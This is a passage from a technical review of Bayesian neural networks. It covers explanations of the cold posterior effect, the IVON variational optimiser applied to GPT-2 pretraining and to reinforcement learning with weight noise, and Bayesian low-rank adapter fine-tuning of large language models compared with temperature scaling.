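An inaccurate sampler was the obvious possible explanation. In a correct simulation, the momentum has a known distribution, so one can check whether its temperature is right. At T = 1, 98.9% of the temperature readings for the ResNet and 95.4% for the CNN-LSTM fell inside their 99% intervals. Without the cyclical steps and layer scales, the figures were 68% and 38%. This check can detect an inaccurate simulation, but not whether the chain has missed part of the posterior.

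Wenzel and colleagues then created a problem where T = 1 had to be best on average. They drew a small network from its prior, used it to label 100 random inputs, and sampled the posterior for networks with one to three layers of ten units. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both predicted best at T = 1. This is good evidence that the missing accept-or-reject step isn't why cooling helps, at least for small networks. The experiment didn't test the effect of minibatch noise, because both samplers used all the data at every step.

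They studied that noise separately by varying the batch size. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 1 remained best for every batch size from 32 to 256. They also estimated the NLL that unlimited samples would give at T = 1, and it was still worse than the cold result.

The IMDB result is less solid. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and got an accuracy of 85.5% and an NLL of 0.35 at T = 1, where the original study had about 81% and 0.45. They did reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10.

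Changing the variance of the Gaussian prior didn't remove the effect either. This shows that cooling doesn't help only by narrowing the prior, since a narrower prior at T = 1 would then have helped as much. Adding layers or units did lower the best temperature in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues also trained a ResNet without augmentation or batch normalisation, and the gain from cooling nearly disappeared. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.02 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the NLL was 0.39 at both temperatures. They called the experiment slightly inconclusive and relied on the IMDB result to argue that augmentation didn't cause the gain.

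Izmailov and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They used Wenzel and colleagues' sampler and switched augmentation and the type of normalisation separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
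| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps when the training data are augmented and hurts when they are not, whichever normalisation the network uses. The table also shows that augmentation achieves little at T = 1. With batch normalisation, it adds half a percentage point of accuracy at T = 1 and almost six points at T = 0.1.

On IMDB, without data augmentation, they ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, while colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. Each temperature had only one chain of 40 samples, but the result agrees with their much longer runs at T = 1, which beat SGD and deep ensembles.

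Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* why augmented copies of a photograph shouldn't count as extra data that sharpens the posterior. A person labelled the original photograph once, and the copies inherit that label, so they aren't independent observations. There is also no natural number of copies, because a photograph can be rotated in infinitely many ways, and counting them all would make the prior irrelevant.

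In practice, training code picks a random version of each image at every step, so it averages the log probability of the label over versions. The result isn't the log of a valid probability. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for one version of an image and 0.5 for another. Averaging the logs amounts to using √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for the correct class and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for the other. These add up to 0.89 rather than 1, and the total changes with the weights and the image.

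Nabarro and colleagues built proper likelihoods by averaging the network's output over versions of the image before taking the log. One can average either the probabilities, which gives 0.7 and 0.3 in the example, or the logits. The choice matters when versions disagree. If two versions give logits of (10, −10) and (−1, 1), averaging the logits gives near certainty in the first class, while averaging the probabilities gives about 0.56 and 0.44.

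In one setting, they fixed a small set of alterations before training, which makes the likelihood exact. In the other, they drew eight new versions each time, which gives a close lower bound. With the 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, cooling still improved predictions in three of the four combinations of setting and averaging method. The exception was averaging logits over a fixed set, which was clearly the worst of their methods. An invalid likelihood therefore can't fully explain why cooling helps.

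Nabarro and colleagues suggest that the absence of the cold posterior effect without augmentation is the artefact. They argue that augmentation improves image classifiers so reliably that a good model should include it, so the temperature that suits a worse model doesn't matter. This is a fair reason to focus on the model with augmentation, but it doesn't show that the exact posterior of that model needs cooling. They used minibatch sampling, and their evidence that it was accurate was the same momentum check that Wenzel and colleagues used.

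*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) supports a middle position. It treats augmentation as a source of misspecification and finds, through theory and experiments, that tempering the likelihood is enough to account for it.

### Curated labels

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain mostly unambiguous pictures because their makers threw out the doubtful ones. The people who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. Aitchison argues that the usual likelihood doesn't account for this selection and so gives each label too little weight.

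In his model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If a network with weights w gives class y a probability p(y | x, w) for a single labeller, the probability that all S choose y is

p(y | x, w)^S

This is a tempered likelihood with T = 1/S. Suppose one network gives the recorded class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. One label favours the first network by a factor of 1.5, and five unanimous labels favour it by a factor of 7.6.

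The model doesn't predict that T = 1/S is exactly right, because the discarded images, which standard training leaves out, also carry information about where labellers disagree. In simulations with a Gaussian process, T = 1 was best when training and testing used the full model, including the discarded images. When Aitchison dropped those images from both training and testing, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S, but when he dropped them only from training, it stayed around 1. Cooling therefore helped in these simulations largely because the test cases, like the training cases, were easy.

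Aitchison tested the idea on real data in three ways. One used Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy photographs with about 50 volunteer labels each. He made one data set from randomly chosen galaxies and another from the galaxies whose volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, the test error and NLL changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set, but by only about 20% on the random set.

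CIFAR-10H provides around 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained on those images and tested on the original training set. Cooling helped a great deal when he used one label per image and far less when he used all 50. As he acknowledges, 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is nearly the same as tempering. Several other explanations would therefore predict the same result.

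In the third test, he replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. With enough noise, the effect disappeared and then reversed, so that temperatures near 1 did best. He takes this as evidence that the prior doesn't cause the effect, since a bad prior should still be bad when the labels are noisy.

Aitchison also found a strong effect in MAP training, which involves no posterior average. But for a single network, tempering the likelihood at temperature T is the same as dividing the prior variance by T, so this result may only mean that his prior was too narrow.

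Curation alone does not easily explain the augmentation table either. The CIFAR-10 labels are equally clean in all four rows, yet cooling hurts in two of them. IMDB also underwent a kind of curation, because its makers left out reviews with middling ratings, but cooling gave no benefit there under HMC.

### Too much label noise in the likelihood

In 2020, Ben Adlam, Jasper Snoek and Samuel Smith proposed a related explanation that doesn't depend on how the data set was created. They suggested that Bayesian networks overestimate how noisy the labels are. In regression, this can be corrected directly, because tempering a Gaussian likelihood is the same as multiplying its noise variance by T. A standard classifier has no noise variance to adjust. Raising the probability of the right class from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.095 to the log-likelihood for an image, so the posterior gives substantial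 weight to networks that are less certain than the labels warrant. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 increases that gain to 0.95.

Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues tested this in 2022 by explicitly including the amount of label noise in the likelihood. According to Arbel and colleagues, modelling this noise correctly removed only part of the cold posterior effect.

If the likelihood is the problem, one would like to say that a tempered posterior is simply the ordinary posterior for a better likelihood. Wilson and Izmailov made this claim in 2020, and Wenzel and colleagues objected that p(y | x, w)^(1/T) isn't a probability distribution. Its sum over classes is

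Z(x, w) = Σ p(y | x, w)^(1/T)

which is below 1 and depends on the weights, so one can't ignore it. With two classes and T = 0.2, Z is 0.59 if the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 if it gives 0.5 and 0.5. Wenzel and colleagues found that adding an extra class to absorb the missing probability would fix the formula. But they considered it "entirely non-Bayesian" to give probability to something that can never happen.

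In Aitchison's model, the extra class represents the event that the labellers disagree and the image is left out of the data set. Its probability, 1 − Z, is the same expression that Wenzel and colleagues had written down.

Another way out is to move Z into the prior. For each training example,

p(y | x, w)^(1/T) = [ p(y | x, w)^(1/T) / Z(x, w) ] · Z(x, w)

The part in brackets is a valid likelihood. The product of the remaining factors over the training images depends on the inputs but not the labels, so it can be treated as part of the prior, where it favours weights that give confident predictions. A tempered posterior can therefore be an ordinary posterior of another model, as Zhang concludes. The predictions made in practice are not quite those of that model, however. Its likelihood turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.88 at T = 0.2, while the usual practice is to cool the posterior and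 then average the original, unsharpened probabilities.

### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior, more than the likelihood, was why cooling helped. When they drew a ResNet's weights from the standard Gaussian prior, the network put nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images into the same few classes. The prior therefore expresses a belief about photographs that hardly anyone holds. Scaling the variance to the size of each layer and fixing the biases near zero didn't help.

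In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Lorenzo Noci and colleagues reproduced the cold posterior effect with a bad prior alone, with artificial curation alone and with data augmentation alone. Augmentation was therefore sufficient but not necessary to produce the effect.

Better priors don't necessarily remove the cold posterior effect in practice. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in fully connected networks. But in their ResNet, the prior with correlated filter weights improved predictions and made the effect larger.

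Cooling repairs one fault of the usual prior. At T = 1, a weight attached to a pixel that is always black keeps its prior variance σ². A cold posterior reduces this variance to Tσ², while a tempered one leaves it at σ². Izmailov and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers on noisy images and found that HMC at T = 1 lost accuracy much faster than SGD as the noise increased, but that the gap closed at T = 0.001. Even where T = 1 is best on ordinary test data, a colder posterior may be more accurate on corrupted inputs.

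### Underfitting

Zhang's theorem, that misspecification makes cooling useful only when the posterior underfits, leaves open why a large network's posterior would underfit. One reason is that random variation in many weights adds up. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian around a MAP estimate, a network drawn at temperature T has a summed training loss that exceeds the MAP network's by about

Tγ / 2

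on average, where γ is MacKay's effective number of parameters. With 50,000 images and a γ of 50,000, that is 0.5 nats per image at T = 1 and 0.05 at T = 0.1.

Averaging many networks recovers some of this loss, and in linear regression the errors cancel completely in the mean prediction. In a classifier, the errors also make the average less confident. This would explain why Wenzel and colleagues found lower optimal temperatures for larger networks. It may also explain part of the effect of augmentation. Fitting many versions of each image constrains more directions in weight space without increasing the total weight of the labels.

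Underfitting is compatible with the other explanations. The posterior would fit the training data less well than it should if the likelihood treated clean labels as noisy, or if the prior favoured implausible functions.

### Temperature and the choice of approximation

All of this assumes that the samples come from something close to the intended posterior. Minibatch samplers tend to produce samples that are too spread out, which cooling can offset. In the earlier SGLD example, gradient noise inflated the variance by 26%, and a temperature of about 0.8 would cancel that. The error would have to be far larger to explain temperatures of 0.1 or less, so it probably isn't the main reason cooling helps on CIFAR-10.

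Mean-field inference has larger errors. Odgers and colleagues show that in their Gaussian examples, it can recover the exact posterior's predictions at an appropriate low temperature. In these examples, the model is correct and exact inference needs no cooling.

Cheng and colleagues varied the temperature for a wider range of approximations. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, all without augmentation. They compared seven methods:

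- Bayes by Backprop and IVON, which are both mean-field;
- a linearised Laplace approximation with a diagonal curvature matrix;
- repulsive ensembles, and a similar method called Stein variational gradient descent, which moves each network using the gradients of all the others;
- versions of these last two with repulsion between the networks' outputs instead of their weights.

For each method, they tried Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, except where the Laplace software didn't support one. They varied the temperature from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and ran every setting with three random seeds.

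At every temperature, the prior had little influence compared with the approximation. Within one method and data set, the accuracy curves for the different priors mostly overlapped. On the other scores, the priors differed most clearly for repulsive ensembles on Fashion-MNIST, but even those differences were small compared with the differences between methods.

Both mean-field methods improved markedly with cooling. Cooling sometimes had a strong effect on the Laplace approximation too, but less consistently. The Laplace approximation did well on NLL and badly on ECE, and its curves had spikes that Cheng and colleagues attribute to tuning for accuracy. Temperature barely affected the results for repulsion between weights and slightly affected those for repulsion between outputs.

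The mean-field result is strong evidence that the approximation can make cooling useful, since there was no augmentation and no consistent difference between priors. The stability of the weight-space ensembles is harder to interpret. In a repulsive ensemble, temperature changes only the balance between two forces:

(1/T) ∇log p(w | D) − ∇log ρ(w)

where ρ is the density of the ensemble members. As T falls, the repulsion becomes negligible and the method turns into an ordinary deep ensemble. But a handful of networks among millions of weights may hardly repel each other at T = 1 either, in which case they are close to MAP solutions at every temperature. Their flat curves then say little about whether the exact posterior would benefit from cooling.

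Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed, so they compared only the priors' shapes. Cooling also changes these shapes. A Cauchy prior raised to the power 10 is a Student-t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which is close to a Gaussian. The priors were therefore more alike at low temperatures, although the accuracy curves overlapped at T = 1 too. They tried only a few learning rates, schedules and batch sizes, so some methods may not have reached their best performance. They advise practitioners to choose the approximation first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and only then try other simple priors. This advice is reasonable for methods of this kind.

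### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations are compatible. Curation, overestimated label noise and careless augmentation might each cause the likelihood to give each image too little weight, and all three can apply to the same data set. A bad prior can add to the problem. Separately, an inaccurate approximation of the posterior can be a cause even when the model is correct. Aitchison expects several causes to contribute, in proportions that depend on the data set and the inference method.

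HMC at T = 1 beat SGD and deep ensembles on both CIFAR-10 and IMDB, so Wenzel and colleagues' results don't show that the Bayes posterior is generally poor. Noci and colleagues produced the cold posterior effect without data augmentation, as did Cheng and colleagues with mean-field methods, so the effect isn't only an artefact of augmentation.

For an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, augmentation is the factor with the clearest evidence, because switching it off removes the benefit of cooling. Its effect on the posterior is less clear, because Izmailov and colleagues left it out of their HMC runs, and Nabarro and colleagues used proper likelihoods but a less reliable sampler. Running HMC at several temperatures with one of those likelihoods would show whether the exact posterior of an augmented model still needs cooling.

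A low optimal temperature can therefore have several causes. In a mean-field network, it probably reflects the mean-field approximation more than the prior or the labels.

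## Results for large networks and language models

Mean-field inference did badly in most earlier comparisons and for a long time was hard to train at scale. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained mean-field versions of networks as large as GPT-2 with an optimiser called IVON (improved variational online Newton), and the results matched or beat ordinary training. They also report predictions from the mean weights alone, so readers can separate the effect of training with weight noise from the effect of averaging.

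### How IVON works

For each weight, IVON stores a mean m, a running average ḡ of the gradient, and a running estimate h of the curvature of the mean training loss. One step does the following for every weight:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number z and set w = m + sz, where s is the current standard deviation.
2. Compute the gradient g of the minibatch loss at w.
3. Estimate the curvature as c = g(w − m)/s².
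4. Update ḡ ← β₁ḡ + (1 − β₁)g and h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)c + (1 − β₂)²(h − c)²/(2(h + δ)).
5. Move the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ).
6. Set the standard deviation: s ← 1/√(N(h + δ)).

Here α is the learning rate, δ the weight decay, and β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1. (Step 5 also corrects ḡ for having started at zero.)

The third step estimates curvature from a single gradient. If the loss near m has slope a and curvature k, the gradient at w = m + sz is a + ksz. Multiplying this gradient by (w − m)/s², which is z/s, gives az/s + kz². Since z averages 0 and z² averages 1, the product averages k. But a single estimate is extremely noisy. With k = 0.05, a = 0.001 and s = 0.004, the slope term alone has a standard deviation of 0.25. IVON therefore needs a β₂ of around 0.99999, which averages over roughly 100,000 steps.

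A noisy estimate can also be negative, which would make the variance meaningless. The last term in the update of h prevents this by keeping the new h + δ to at least half its old value.

Weight decay acts as the prior, as in ordinary training, and here the prior variance is 1/(Nδ). For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and δ = 0.00005, the prior standard deviation is 0.125. The posterior standard deviation is also 0.125 for a weight with h = 0, but falls to 0.004 for one with h = 0.05. Replacing N in step 6 with a larger number λ gives a cold posterior with T = N/λ.

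### Better training or better averaging?

Shen and colleagues compared IVON with SGD and with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. SGD had the same weight decay as IVON, so it provides a MAP baseline with the same prior. For the averaged predictions, they used 64 sampled networks.

| Network and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AdamW | 75.16% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
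| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SGD | 76.63% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, IVON mean | 77.30% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, IVON averaged | 77.46% | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, AdamW | 64.12% | 3.357 | 0.278 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SGD | 74.46% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, IVON mean | 74.51% | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, IVON averaged | 75.14% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

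On ImageNet, IVON is 0.83 percentage points more accurate than SGD. Most of this gain comes from training, since the mean weights alone give 0.67 points and averaging over the posterior adds 0.16. Averaging improves calibration more, reducing the expected calibration error from 0.035 to 0.022. Shen and colleagues suggest that training with weight noise helps partly by finding flatter minima.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the gain comes almost entirely from averaging. The mean weights are no more accurate than SGD's and have a worse NLL, but averaging reduces the NLL by 0.37. Averaging may matter more here than on ImageNet because CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, so its posterior should be wider. The split also depends on the network, since with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 the mean weights alone are a percentage point more accurate than SGD's.

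On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet had a test NLL of 0.219 when trained with IVON and 0.289 with Bayes by Backprop. Both methods are mean-field, so some of the poor results for mean-field inference were due to optimisation rather than the independence assumption. An ensemble of five SGD networks did better than a single IVON run, with an NLL of 0.198. Combining five IVON runs lowered the NLL to 0.179. An earlier version of this combination won both tracks of the 2021 competition to match HMC's predictions.

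IVON isn't always easy to use and is likely to need some tuning on a new problem. On CIFAR-10, lowering the starting value of h from 0.5 to 0.001, which makes the initial noise much larger, reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 9.9%, no better than guessing. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds for a network with 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. IVON was also one of the weaker methods in Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

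### Pretraining language models

Shen and colleagues also trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity here is the exponential of the NLL per token.

| Model | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | Difference in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.01 |
| 355 million weights | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.03 |
| 773 million weights | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.03 |

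Averaging over the posterior improved perplexity further, but only with more than eight sampled networks. IVON's training loss was as low as AdamW's or lower, whereas a regulariser that mainly reduced overfitting should raise the training loss while lowering the test loss. IVON seems to have optimised these models better, so the results are weak evidence for regularisation by the prior.

The improvement required extra computation. Pretraining the smallest model took 18.5 hours with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW, and the middle one took 44.7 and 37.5 hours. AdamW could have run about 20% more training steps in the time IVON took, which would probably have narrowed the gap. Shen and colleagues attribute the overhead to weight sampling and an unoptimised implementation. The overhead was smaller in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025), where training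 with IVON took between 0.8% and 4.2% longer.

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, tried to speed up IVON by reducing the noise in its minibatch gradients. Their method saves an earlier copy of the posterior, along with its gradient G on a batch ten times the usual size. At each step, it computes the minibatch gradient under both the current and the saved posterior and uses

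g_current − κ(g_saved − G)

where κ sets the strength of the correction. If a minibatch happens to be unusual, both of its gradients tend to be off in the same direction, so much of the error cancels.

The correction lowered the 125-million-weight model's perplexity to 17.4, compared with 18.0 for plain IVON and 18.4 for AdamW. But each corrected step takes about three times as many gradient computations, and tripling the batch size gave similar results. In an ImageNet test where every method used the same number of training examples, the corrected version matched SGD, AdamW and plain IVON.

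The differences between optimisers in these results are also small. AdamW's perplexity for the 125-million-weight model was 18.1 in the first study and 18.4 in the second, which followed the same set-up. That difference is larger than IVON's original advantage of 0.2. The ImageNet result suggests that IVON's two-point lead over AdamW in 2024 depended on the training settings.

### Weight noise in reinforcement learning

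IVON has since trained models about nine times the size of the largest GPT-2 run, but starting from pretrained weights. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) used it for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two 7-billion-weight models, Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math. The paper left learning the weight distribution during pretraining for future work because of the computation required.

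Their baseline, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. It scores an answer with reward r as

(r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If all the answers are wrong, the group provides no learning signal. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 72% of the time.

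A common remedy is to choose tokens more randomly, but this can't change which token is most probable. Adding noise to the weights can change it, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues generated answers with networks sampled by IVON. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with every method using 16 answers per problem.

| Training method | Olmo 3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.0% | 32.7% |
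| GRPO | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| One sampled network per step | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| Four sampled networks, scored separately | 43.2% | 46.4% |
| Four sampled networks, scored together | 44.0% | 46.9% |

The standard errors are about 0.5 points for Olmo 3 and 0.4 for Qwen. Scoring the four networks' answers together worked best, and the gains were largest on the hardest mathematics problems. On a programming benchmark, the same method raised Olmo 3's score from 13.8 to 15.2. However, using several sampled networks took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO.

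The weight noise here is for exploration, and it is much smaller than Bayes' rule would give. Venkatkrishna and colleagues set λ to 10⁹ for Olmo 3, which makes the noise about 240 times narrower than it would be if λ equalled N, the number of training problems (about 17,000). With λ = 10⁸, the best method's accuracy fell to zero. The training objective is also a reward rather than a log-likelihood, so there is no ordinary posterior to approximate.

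It's not clear how much the learned widths contribute. During supervised fine-tuning, fewer than 8% of the curvature estimates moved more than 10% from their starting values, and reusing the estimates for reinforcement learning made no noticeable difference. But fixed noise of the same overall size did worse than GRPO, so updating the widths during reinforcement learning seemed to help.

### What happens as the data grow

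With a fixed prior variance, the prior's influence on the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The posterior variance of a weight that the data determine also falls roughly as 1/N. Suppose each training example adds 0.01 to the curvature for some weight, and the prior variance is 1.

| Training examples | Share of fitted value kept | Posterior standard deviation |
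|---|---|---|
| 640 | 86% | 0.37 |
| 10,234 | 99% | 0.10 |
| 1,281,167 | 99.99% | 0.009 |

With a dataset the size of ImageNet, the prior and averaging over the posterior have almost no effect for a weight that the data constrain well. Where the data hardly constrain a weight, its posterior keeps most of the prior's width, which can affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

The combined effect of noise in many weights can also remain large. With γ effective parameters and N training examples, posterior noise adds about γ/(2N) nats per example to the training loss. Since γ can't exceed the number of weights, this is at most about 0.04 nats per token for a model with 773 million weights trained on 10 billion distinct tokens. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet the limit is about 10 nats per image, which is too high to show that weight noise is negligible.

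Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, tested the effect of data size by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on nested subsets of 160 to 10,234 examples from WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions with two possible answers. Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores on the small subsets, but the methods' performance converged as the data grew.

This matches the theory's prediction, although the number of passes through the data may have contributed. Unless stated otherwise, training ran for 5,000 steps with four examples each, which is 125 passes through the smallest subset and about two through the largest. Ordinary training therefore had much more opportunity to overfit on the small subsets.

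### Posteriors over low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning often uses only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that Bayesian methods should therefore help more in fine-tuning than in pretraining, where data are plentiful and the resulting models are already reasonably well calibrated.

Most of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

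W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the thin matrices B and A together have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A zero-centred Gaussian prior on A and B gives a prior on W centred on the pretrained weights. This prior on W is much more informative than the usual vague prior, because pretraining has determined its centre.

Yang and colleagues applied a linearised KFAC Laplace approximation to about 6 million adapter weights in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. One of the KFAC matrices for each adapter would have been as large as W₀, so they stored a low-rank approximation of it. They set the prior width by maximising the evidence, so they needed no validation data. The table shows results for the 640-example subset of WinoGrande.

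| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4% | 3.15 | 0.312 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67.8% | 2.81 | 0.294 |
| Three-network ensemble | 68.0% | 2.46 | 0.247 |
| Laplace, last layer | 67.4% | 0.98 | 0.228 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 67.3% | 0.60 | 0.021 |

A model that gave both answers a probability of 0.5 would have an NLL of 0.69. Ordinary fine-tuning has a far higher NLL, even though it is right two-thirds of the time, because it assigns extremely high probabilities to its wrong answers. The ensemble helps little, while the full Laplace approximation almost removes the calibration error without improving accuracy. On BoolQ, the largest of the six data sets, the NLL fell only from 0.35 to 0.34.

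The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, Yang and colleagues tested the model on four-option questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. In computer science, the Laplace approximation reduced the NLL from 1.90 to 1.35. In the other three subjects, the NLL was still between 1.50 and 1.74, worse than the 1.39 from giving each option equal probability.

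*BLoB* (2024) learns a mean-field Gaussian over A during fine-tuning and keeps B fixed for each prediction, because noise in both matrices made training unstable. The resulting weights in W are correlated, as with the low-rank factors of Toure and Stephens. On the same WinoGrande subset and base model, ordinary fine-tuning had an accuracy of 69.0% and an NLL of 3.17. BLoB had 70.9% and 0.91 with its mean weights, and 69.1% and 0.63 when averaging ten sampled networks. Most of the reduction in NLL therefore came from training with noise. Averaging reduced NLL further but lost almost all of the gain in accuracy.

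*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) used IVON to train the adapters of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. The table shows means over the same six tasks, and each variational average uses ten samples.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 1.74 | 0.187 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 79.2% | 0.55 | 0.082 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 0.65 | 0.109 |
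| BLoB, averaged | 78.4% | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 0.80 | 0.133 |
| IVON, averaged | 80.7% | 0.65 | 0.101 |

IVON is the most accurate, but BLoB and the Laplace approximation have lower NLL and ECE. Cong and colleagues also pruned the adapters after training by zeroing the 10% of weights with the largest variance. This substantially improved calibration, so the IVON rows reflect both variational training and pruning. IVON added less than 1% to the time per training step.

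Averaging had a similar effect in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026). Compared with using the mean weights, averaging over eight networks sampled by IVON changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points and mostly improved the scores that depend on confidence.

Cong and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each mathematical word problem and took a majority vote. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights scored 66.9% after fine-tuning with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights and 68.7% with answers from four sampled networks. The advantage over AdamW grew to 3.7 points with 512 answers.

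### Comparison with temperature scaling

Ordinary fine-tuning produces such overconfident networks that almost any method of reducing confidence looks good by comparison. Temperature scaling is a fairer baseline. It divides all the logits by one constant, which is chosen on validation data and is unrelated to the posterior temperature T. This leaves the predicted classes unchanged and needs only one network.

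Yang and colleagues compared temperature scaling with the Laplace approximation, holding back 20% of the training data for validation. On the small WinoGrande subset, temperature scaling reduced the NLL from 2.75 to 0.68, and the Laplace approximation reduced it to 0.66. Across the six data sets, the Laplace approximation's NLL was lower by 0.01 to 0.05. Temperature scaling therefore achieved most of the improvement by fitting a single constant, although the Laplace approximation can also be tuned using the model evidence instead of a validation set, which leaves all the data for training.

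Samplawski and colleagues compared more methods on Qwen3 models, including BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB. ScalaBL learns a distribution over just eight numbers per adapted matrix. TFB, described in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), adds noise to a trained adapter and increases the noise until the loss on a chosen data set starts to rise. Both data sets in the table consist of science questions.

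| Method | ARC-Challenge, 0.6 billion weights: accuracy | NLL | ECE | OpenBookQA, 1.7 billion weights: accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.1% | 3.96 | 0.363 | 81.9% | 0.637 | 0.105 |
| Temperature scaling | 60.1% | 1.06 | 0.084 | 81.9% | 0.506 | 0.042 |
| Ten-network ensemble | 62.3% | 2.53 | 0.245 | 81.5% | 0.616 | 0.100 |
| Laplace | 58.3% | 1.03 | 0.057 | 82.3% | 0.516 | 0.049 |
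| BLoB | 63.3% | 0.90 | 0.045 | 81.6% | 0.506 | 0.046 |
| ScalaBL | 62.8% | 1.02 | 0.122 | 80.2% | 0.541 | 0.044 |
| TFB | 60.4% | 2.03 | 0.224 | 81.6% | 0.535 | 0.047 |

BLoB clearly beats temperature scaling on ARC-Challenge, where it also improves accuracy, but the two are practically tied on OpenBookQA. The comparison slightly favours temperature scaling, because it uses extra labelled examples that the other methods could have trained on.

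Samplawski and colleagues point out that fine-tuning hardly improves accuracy on several of the usual benchmarks. In one of their examples, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They say that with so little to learn from the training data, Bayesian fine-tuning becomes a very resource-intensive way to calibrate the model. The sampling methods need ten forward passes per prediction, and the Laplace approximation needs much more memory than the other methods.

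They therefore also tested whether the uncertainty was useful. When they added noise to medical images, most of the Bayesian methods assigned much lower confidence to their wrong predictions than ordinary fine-tuning did, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in choosing which examples to label. The task was to match a graph to one of four formulas, starting from ten labelled examples and adding ten at a time. The Bayesian methods picked examples on which their sampled networks disagreed, while the single-network methods picked those with the least certain predictions. All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation had a better NLL than the single-network ones, and ScalaBL did especially well. BLoB, which had led in calibration, did only about as well as Monte Carlo dropout.
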